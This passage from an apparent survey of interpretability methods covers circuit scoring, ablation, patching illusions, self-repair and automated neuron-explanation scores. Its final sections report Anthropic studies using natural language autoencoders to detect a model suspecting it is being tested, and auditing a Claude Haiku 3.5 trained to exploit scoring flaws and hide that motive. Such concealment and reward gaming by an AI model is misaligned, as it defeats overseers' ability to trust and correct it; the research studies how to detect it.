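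The indirect-object circuit originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, although ablating connections best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Ablating at every token position lowered the score. A circuit that scores above 100% favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so it is no more faithful than one that scores equally far below 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that scored 348%.

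The score even depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first. Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts, so a circuit can score well on average but match the model on few of the prompts.

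Miller and colleagues also explained why ACDC, the automatic search program, had recovered the known circuits of two small transformers only when it replaced activations with zeros. One of these transformers calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's, and one of its connections carries only the position of each token. Position is the same for every input, so replacing the activation with one from another input leaves it intact, while replacing it with zero destroys it. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit when activations are replaced with zeros, but not when they are replaced with activations from another input. Conmy and colleagues had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for replacement with activations from other inputs, ACDC and two rival programs all recovered it perfectly.

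Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Replacing activations with zeros tests for everything the model needs to produce the correct name, including the decision to output a name at all. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences tests only how the model chooses between the names. This explains the disagreement about zeros well, because the two circuits are for different tasks. But it does not justify the spread caused by the order of averaging, which has nothing to do with the task.

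### Would the same search find the same circuit again?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and asked how much it would change with another sample. They drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, searched for a circuit in each, and compared every pair of circuits by their Jaccard index:

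J = (connections in both circuits)/(connections in either circuit)

Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or about 0.54. Across three tasks and three models, the index averaged 0.56 when the researchers sampled the prompts with replacement. It was higher, about 0.8, when they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones. Sampling with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third, so the searches had less varied data, which may explain part of the difference.

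Some of the variation comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the effect varied between prompts by about half its average size. The rest comes from approximating these effects with gradients, which most researchers do because exact measurement is slow. With a common approximation, the variation often exceeded the average.

Changing the settings could produce an almost entirely different circuit. In a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections for the task of completing a year with a later one. Another produced a circuit of 10, only 3 of which were also in the first. The two circuits matched the full model's answer on 81% and 80% of prompts, respectively. The circuits for the indirect-object task were also unstable, but they had 3 to 12 connections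 and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is little evidence of whether a good circuit would be stable.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They studied only one family of search methods, but any method that averages noisy effects and then applies a cut-off can turn small fluctuations into different circuits.

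### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues reported a match between causal tracing and their ROME edits by averaging over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work better in layers where its tracing effect is large.

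The tracing effect did not predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the usual place for a ROME edit in this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, other measures of success and another dataset. They also tried tasks that should depend more on where a fact is stored, such as erasing it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation, and it explained the most when the editing task used the same noisy input as tracing.

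Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can override that information. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for a claim about where a fact is stored, although many researchers had used edits to confirm such claims.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

A possible reason for this mismatch came from experiments on single directions. Researchers who think that features are directions want to patch one direction v and leave the rest of an activation alone. If a is the activation from the source run, b is the activation from the target run, and v has length 1, the patched activation is

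b + (v · a − v · b) v

A method called distributed alignment search learns v by adjusting it until the patch changes the output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the result can mislead, using a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The output ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always 0. Only h₃ carries the number. Now take a source run with x = 5 and a target run with x = 1, and patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes

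0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The patch seems to show where the network stores x, but h₃ is still 1. The difference in h₁, which the output does not depend on, has changed h₂ to a value it never takes on a real input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the indirect-object task. They looked for a direction in GPT-2 small that encodes which of the two names came first. Patching this direction should make the model predict the wrong name. They searched in one MLP layer, which the original study had found unimportant, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

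| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of the direction that cannot reach the output eliminated most of the effect in the MLP layer, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. When the MLP layer's weights were replaced with random ones, a search still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger than before. A search for a direction that changes the output can therefore succeed in a layer that has learned nothing.

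They also showed that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention on a single direction. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues found.

### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

The group that had developed distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that such directions are real facts about a network's geometry. The copying network can be described in a different way, using v, a second direction u = (1, −1, 0)/√2, and h₃. The contributions to the output are then x from v, −x from u, and x from h₃:

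x − x + x = x

In this description, v carries a real copy of the number that u normally cancels, and the patch changes one copy without the other. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions of the small network are equally good, but they find the second implausible for language models, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain a pair of signals that cancel exactly.

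Wu and colleagues also calculated that removing the disconnected part of the obviously correct direction, h₃, reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject h₃. But they did not rescale the remaining direction to length 1. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both h₃ and the suspicious direction v, so the test can't distinguish them. This is because only one direction in this small network affects the output, and patching it always transfers the full effect. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 768 such directions, so the test is more informative there.

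Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. They think a patch that changes only 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything. The logit difference can make such a patch look more effective than it is, because the difference halves when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, which changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, and that three with this much effect would reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues also note that the fact-recall experiments trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may not work for any others.

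Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the indirect-object task and changed about 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream, compared with 4% by intervening on the MLP layer. Both groups therefore place the information about name order in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither would accept the MLP direction as an explanation of how the model does the task.

### Repair after ablation

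Patching can reveal an effect that the model doesn't normally use, while ablation can hide an effect the model does use when other components compensate. Wang and colleagues had found that when they removed the name mover heads, backup heads took over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for such self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 prompts about facts and a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters.

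They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's chosen answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and everything after it responds. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should have been at least as large, since ablation might also damage later layers.

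Two responses explain the difference. After the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the chosen answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that had contributed 10 points to the logit would lower it by only about 3 points. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused self-repair, but this model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for it.

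McGrath and colleagues describe two simple networks in which ablating a component x doesn't change the output. In the first, a later part always subtracts whatever x adds, so x never affects the output. In the second, x produces the output, but a backup takes over when x is missing. To distinguish the two networks, a researcher has to measure what the later parts contribute before and after the ablation.

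Layers also counteract one another in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write a vector that partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where zero would mean the two were unrelated. The pattern was absent early in training, and in Llama 3.1 the correction's strength depended on how much the previous layer had contributed. Some apparent self-repair may therefore be an ordinary correction that shrinks when there is less to correct. GPT-2 does not show the pattern, so this correction cannot explain its backup name movers.

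### Several explanations that fit

Better methods and more data might reduce all these problems. A separate problem is that an explanation may not be identifiable, meaning that the evidence does not single it out. In that case, even unlimited data of the same kind will leave several candidates.

The logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, can be computed in more than one way. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, while another checks whether only the first is true or only the second is. Both give the same answer for all four possible inputs, so only evidence from inside the network could tell them apart. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained very small networks on functions of this kind and searched exhaustively for explanations. A single network could contain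 dozens of circuits that each computed the function perfectly, and most of these circuits could be read as logic gates in many different ways. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not identify a single explanation either, because more than one algorithm fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in several places.

An exhaustive search is possible only in tiny networks, and a richer task might rule out more candidates. But non-identifiability in a larger model would produce results like the two Llama circuits, which shared 3 connections and performed equally well. Méloux and colleagues caution that such instability does not prove non-identifiability, because noise could also cause it.

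*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reached a more general conclusion about testing whether a network implements an algorithm. Such a test needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm fits every network. As long as the activations differ from one input to the next, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the variables itself. In language models with random weights, which cannot do the indirect-object task, their maps still reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

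Hewitt and Liang had found the same weakness in probes in 2019, when a large probe learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Intervening on the model does not remove this weakness if the researcher also trains the map that determines where to intervene. Restricting the map to linear functions helps, but the result then depends on the assumption that the network stores its variables linearly. The experiment with random MLP weights shows that even choosing a single direction can allow too much freedom.

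### Two accounts of one small network

Choosing between explanations can be hard even for a network with a single hidden layer, as one dispute shows. The network's task is to combine two elements of a mathematical group. For example, given two ways of shuffling five cards, it names the single shuffle that has the same result as doing one after the other. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed that neurons in the same kind of network track cosets, which are sets of related shuffles, such as all those that move the first card to third place.

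Both accounts had passed peer review. A third study, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, by Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, found structure in the networks that both had missed. According to Lan and colleagues, the study showed that each account was partly correct, and that the two could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

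It also used a stricter test, which turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, so checking all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would establish the accuracy, but a good explanation should provide a guarantee with less work. The new explanation did so three times faster than checking every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks trained, and less for the rest. Neither of the earlier explanations alone gave a useful guarantee. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a high patching score, because an explanation that omits something important leaves a gap in the proof. But it does not rule out a different explanation that would support an equally good proof.

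### Hypothesis tests for circuits

For circuits in language models, where such proofs are out of reach, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis and asks whether the data give good reason to reject it. Three of their tests take as the null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal in some respect:

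| Property | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better on a given input |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's |
| Minimality | Each connection in the circuit matters more than a connection added at random |

These roughly correspond to the faithfulness, completeness and minimality of Wang and colleagues, but add a rule for deciding when a gap is too large to be chance. A circuit passes unless the test finds good evidence against it, so passing is easier with a small sample, and with enough data even a trivial flaw leads to rejection. Shi and colleagues therefore added two less strict tests, which a circuit passes only if the data count against the null hypothesis. One null hypothesis is that the circuit preserves the model's behaviour no better than random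 circuits do. The other is that removing the circuit does no more damage than removing random parts of the model.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from small transformers that researchers had built to run known programs, and these had the ideal properties. This is a useful check on the tests, which should accept circuits known to be correct. The other four, including the indirect-object circuit, came from trained models and met the criteria to varying degrees. This suggests that they capture part of the computation, though how much still depends on the ablation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the tests evaluate one fixed circuit and do not show whether a new sample of prompts would have led to a different one.

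## Scoring written explanations of neurons and features with language models

Statistical tests can check a proposed circuit, but people cannot label every part of a large model by hand. Even GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 both to write an explanation of each neuron and to test it, which gave each explanation a numerical score. Such scores became the main evidence that a neuron or feature is interpretable, and researchers then had to work out what the scores measure.

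### Predicting activations from an explanation

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts on which the neuron was most active, with the activations, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give a second copy of GPT-4 the explanation and other excerpts without their activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token, from 0 to 10. This step is called simulation.
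4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the text consisted of 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, and GPT-4 wrote each explanation from the top five. If aₜ is the real activation on token t, sₜ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is the correlation

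r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²)

Suppose that a neuron fires only on "dog", and GPT-4 has explained it as "words for animals":

| | My | dog | chased | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The averages are 2 and 4, so the score for this sentence is

r = 60/√(80 × 120) ≈ 0.61

The explanation "dogs" would have scored 1. Halving all the simulated values would not change the score, because a correlation does not depend on scale. In practice, the sums run over all the tokens in several excerpts. Most neurons fire rarely, so Bills and colleagues mixed random excerpts with some that strongly activated the neuron.

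Most scores were low. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) sampled 400 neurons from the published data and found an average score of 0.160. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

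A low score does not show whether the neuron lacks a simple meaning or GPT-4 failed to find it, and people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. When Lee and colleagues simplified the prompt for a weaker explainer, GPT-3.5, the average score of randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. The same change made no clear difference with GPT-4.

Bills and colleagues also searched for explainable directions in one layer by adjusting each direction to raise its explanation score. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that these directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the search optimized the score, this result shows that directions with simple descriptions exist, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

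Researchers had already scored labels against activations in image networks. Network Dissection, a 2017 method described in Bau Lab's course notes *Neuron Interpretation*, marks the parts of each image where a filter's activation is in its top 1%. A separate program marks where a concept such as "dog" appears. The score is the overlap between the two areas, measured by the Jaccard index, which Méloux and colleagues later used to compare circuits.

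Network Dissection can only choose labels from a fixed list of concepts. MILAN, a method from 2022, writes free text instead. If E is the set of image regions that activate a neuron, MILAN looks for the description d that maximizes

log P(d | E) − log P(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions over generic ones, such as "objects", that would suit almost any image.

### Detection and fuzzing

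Simulation required too much compute once researchers wanted to label the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A single project could produce millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five scores that required less compute, and two of them, detection and fuzzing, became common.

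For detection, a language model gets the explanation and a whole passage, and has to decide whether the passage activates the feature. For fuzzing, some of the tokens are marked, and the model has to decide whether the marked tokens are what the explanation describes. Detection can reward an explanation that names the right topic but the wrong words, whereas fuzzing is meant to catch this. A common way to score the answers is balanced accuracy:

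balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating examples accepted + share of other examples rejected)

If the model accepts 17 of 20 activating examples and rejects 4 of 5 non-activating examples, the score is ½ × (0.85 + 0.80) = 0.825, compared with 0.5 on average for random guessing.

EleutherAI, the research group behind these scores, had another reason to replace simulation. It tends to score overly broad explanations too highly, as with "words for animals" above. If a feature fires on "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that predicts a high activation on every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

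A third score from Paulo and colleagues, intervention scoring, rates descriptions of how changing a feature affects the model's output. With it, they found good explanations for some features that the other scores had missed. They also found sparse autoencoder features much more interpretable than neurons, which conflicts with Cammarata's later case for neurons.

### Whether a high score means a correct explanation

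OpenAI acknowledged that its explanations only describe a correlation between text and activations, so even explanations with high scores might fail on unfamiliar text. The explanations also leave out how a neuron affects the rest of the model. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences, and the explanation "fires on full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

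Bills and colleagues did have a test that measured effects. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured D, the average change in the model's predictions:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated activations)/D(average activation)

An explanation scores 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if the simulated activations preserve those predictions no better than the neuron's average activation does. This test took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation between simulated and real activations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

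Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, set a stricter standard. If a neuron represents a concept, it should fire on all the text that refers to the concept and on no other text. Two measures show how an explanation falls short:

precision = (cases where the explanation predicts firing and the neuron fires)/(cases where the explanation predicts firing)

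recall = (cases where the explanation predicts firing and the neuron fires)/(cases where the neuron fires)

In the example sentence, "words for animals" has perfect recall but only 50% precision, because it wrongly predicts that the neuron will fire on "cat". Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons to check whether the concept affects the model's output through each one. They applied both tests to GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. Even the most confidently scored explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

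The error rates are partly due to the stricter standard, since a score of 0.8 was only meant to show that an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. The weak effects are also ambiguous, because a model can spread a concept over many neurons or compensate when one changes. But both results are reasons not to treat a high simulation score as proof that a neuron represents the concept in its label.

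Huang and colleagues also questioned whether ordinary language is precise enough for these explanations. According to Atkinson and Feucht, many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague. Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be better, which would make explanations easier to test but harder for most people to read.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores themselves in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They put many scores into one mathematical framework, then ran two sanity checks on them, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done for saliency maps. One check randomly deletes many of the correct labels marking which inputs match an explanation, and the other adds many wrong ones. A useful score should fall in both cases, but many common scores hardly changed.

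A neuron that fires on 100 of 100,000 sentences, all of them about dogs, shows how this can happen:

| Sentences labelled "dog" | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Only 50 of the correct 100 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0.71 |
| The correct 100 and 100 wrong ones | 50% | 100% | 99.95% | 0.71 |

Precision does not fall when labels are deleted, and recall does not fall when labels are wrong. Wrong labels barely lower balanced accuracy either, because they affect only 100 of the 99,900 sentences that do not activate the neuron. Detection has the same weakness if its non-activating passages are chosen at random, because an overly broad explanation will rarely be wrong about them.

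### Repeating the evaluation

A score can be too noisy to use even if it measures the right thing. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features from sparse autoencoders trained on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, then changed one part of the procedure at a time. They used other collections of text, drew new examples from the same collection, switched the explainer model and paraphrased the explanations.

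For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = (variance between features)/(variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much the same feature's score moves from one run to the next. If half the features always score 0.8 and the other half always score 0.4, the ICC is 1. If every feature jumps between 0.8 and 0.4 at random, the ICC is close to 0, although the average over all features is still 0.6. van der Ben and colleagues consider values below 0.5 poor and values above 0.75 good. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

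| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Just drawing new examples from the same text made the simulation scores of individual features almost meaningless. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording of an explanation changed, which suggests that fuzzing partly measures phrasing. Detection scores were the most stable overall, but they also held up badly when the examples changed.

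The scoring procedure affected these scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did, although researchers often use them to decide which design is best. On Pythia, which examples were drawn accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the design accounted for less than 7%. On Apertus, the design accounted for at most 11% of the variance in any score. That maximum was for detection scores, where the choice of text accounted for 50%.

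Some variation between texts is legitimate, since a feature for programming code should score differently on Wikipedia. But that does not explain why the ten best features on one general collection of web text overlapped less than chance would predict with the ten best on another.

Random noise matters most when researchers want to pick out particular features. It largely averages out when they compare the means of hundreds of features, but the choice of text can also shift the mean. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four text collections. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only one layer of each model and used a single scorer model, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. They recommend repeating an evaluation with several random draws and reporting how stable the scores are, which would improve evaluations with little extra effort.

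### Scoring without the explanation

In a December 2026 preprint, Chen asked whether a scorer could do well without using the explanation. Chen used fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions of features. In a typical test, a language model judges 20 activating examples and five others.

According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, the test marks random tokens in the non-activating examples in the same proportion as in the activating ones. Chen reconstructed the marks and found an average of 3.6 in the non-activating examples and 1.9 in the activating ones. The numbers differ because the program marks only tokens with at least 30% of the example's highest activation in activating examples, but counts every active token, however weak, to decide how many to mark in the others.

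Counting the marks is therefore enough to get most of the answers right. Chen's rule is to answer "no" if an example has exactly the number of marks the program gives to non-activating examples, and "yes" otherwise. Over 1,001 tests of 500 features from GPT-2 small, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because somebody has to supply that number for the rule. Chen found another rule that needs only the marks. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. A small set of results from a newer model, Gemma, did not settle whether this second rule also scores higher there.

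Simulation data contained similar clues. Neuronpedia cuts most of its short excerpts so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. Predicting a high activation there and zero everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.732. In the data from Bills and colleagues, the files list each neuron's five most activating excerpts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for the rest scores 0.227, more than GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this clue. But since a prediction that treats all tokens in an excerpt alike can score higher, GPT-4's score is little evidence that it can pick out the right tokens within an excerpt.

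The language models probably did not rely on the number of marks. When Chen gave both kinds of example the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to 0.499, no better than guessing, while the score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original models, changed by only 0.001. Even so, a high score is poor evidence for an explanation if a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher.

Chen proposes that a scorer should beat the best rule that ignores the explanation, and should lose that advantage when given an explanation meant for another feature. These requirements are similar to the control tasks for probes, which measured how well a probe could do without help from grammar. At least one scorer, a commercial model called Jev, met both requirements. On new excerpts without the positional clue, its average correlation was 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled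 ones.

None of this shows that published rankings of features or sparse autoencoders are wrong. A clue that raises every score by a similar amount leaves the order unchanged, and a preregistered test found no evidence that the positional clue had reordered features. But the test also found no such evidence when Chen planted a clue in half the features, so it may be too weak to detect the problem.

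### Descriptions that agents write and test

Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* reflects several of these criticisms. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a description of it, rather than summarize a fixed set of top examples. The researchers then used the descriptions in three tests.

In the first test, detection, a model given only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The second test combined simulation with ablation, as Bills and colleagues had done for a few neurons. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and putting simulated activations in its place repaired 73% of the damage that this method could repair. In the third test, input synthesis, a model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than any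 text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The three tests catch different mistakes. A description that is too broad can pass detection, because random text is easy to rule out, and one that is too narrow can pass input synthesis, because one kind of text is enough to activate the neuron. Both should do poorly when simulated activations replace the real ones, because either error would disturb the model. The 73% is therefore the most informative of the three results, but it covers only strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, which Tigges and colleagues argue matter most for the model.

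### Training explanations to be reversible

All these scores judge an explanation after a model has written it. Anthropic has instead trained a model to write explanations that score well. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of the language model they wanted to study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector h into a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, has to recover the vector from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

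L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L/(average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished natural language autoencoders (NLAs) scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In simulation, a good explanation lets a reader predict one neuron's activations on many tokens, whereas an NLA explanation has to let a reader rebuild thousands of numbers for a single token. Training on the score also creates a new risk that the two models will develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text degenerated into nonsense while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which guessed from the original text what a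 language model would represent at that point. The explanations would therefore sound plausible from the start, even if they were not faithful.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. They also tested whether the explanations revealed facts that the activations should contain. Performance improved during training on all five tests, but sometimes only slightly, as on one classification task where it rose from 83% to 86%.

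Many individual claims in the explanations were false. For a text about Korean history, one explanation named a source that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved, so a good reconstruction score does not show that each claim is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges explanations one claim at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, were more likely to be true. They could check these patterns only for claims about the text, not for claims about the model's reasoning.

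### Interventions and audits with NLAs

The reconstructor also lets researchers test an explanation by editing it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA explanation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Rabbit" disappeared from the model's completions, and "mouse" or "house" replaced it about half the time.

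The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 had been asked for an odd number, but usually gave an even one because its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, and random changes to the activation had less effect. This result is better evidence that the explanation described something the model used, though the behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

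Anthropic has used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. According to its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the NLAs indicated such suspicions on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. Because nobody can directly observe whether the model has a suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect it, for instance by rewriting test questions to look more like real requests. The rates of indicated suspicion mostly moved in the expected direction.

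*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. The explanations make a stronger claim, that the model is thinking about being tested. The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own, because the researchers counted a whole response as suspicious if the explanation for any one of 50 sampled tokens was suspicious.

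For the most practical test, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and to hide this motive. An AI auditor then had to discover the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

This is a real improvement on a hard task, but the researchers trained the NLA on the layer where earlier work had located a feature for the hidden motive, and an ordinary auditor would lack that help. NLAs trained on a later layer did not reveal the motive directly. When the auditor could search only text from the first stage of training, which included the documents that had taught the model about the scoring flaws, plain text search worked well and the NLA added nothing. When the auditor could search data from every stage, the NLA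 helped it succeed more often.

Another objection is that an NLA might only reconstruct the text the model is reading and add nothing about the model's internal state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The NLAs, which other researchers had trained on the original models, named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The NLAs could not have copied the word from the text, but they might have guessed it from the hints.

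Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the model with the secret and had an NLA describe the difference. If both models read the same text, the subtraction should cancel most of what the text alone reveals. The descriptions still recovered the secret word for most of the models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead tests whether an NLA can recover facts that the text never states, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English.

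## 2023 to 2026: sparse autoencoders and the return of the random baseline

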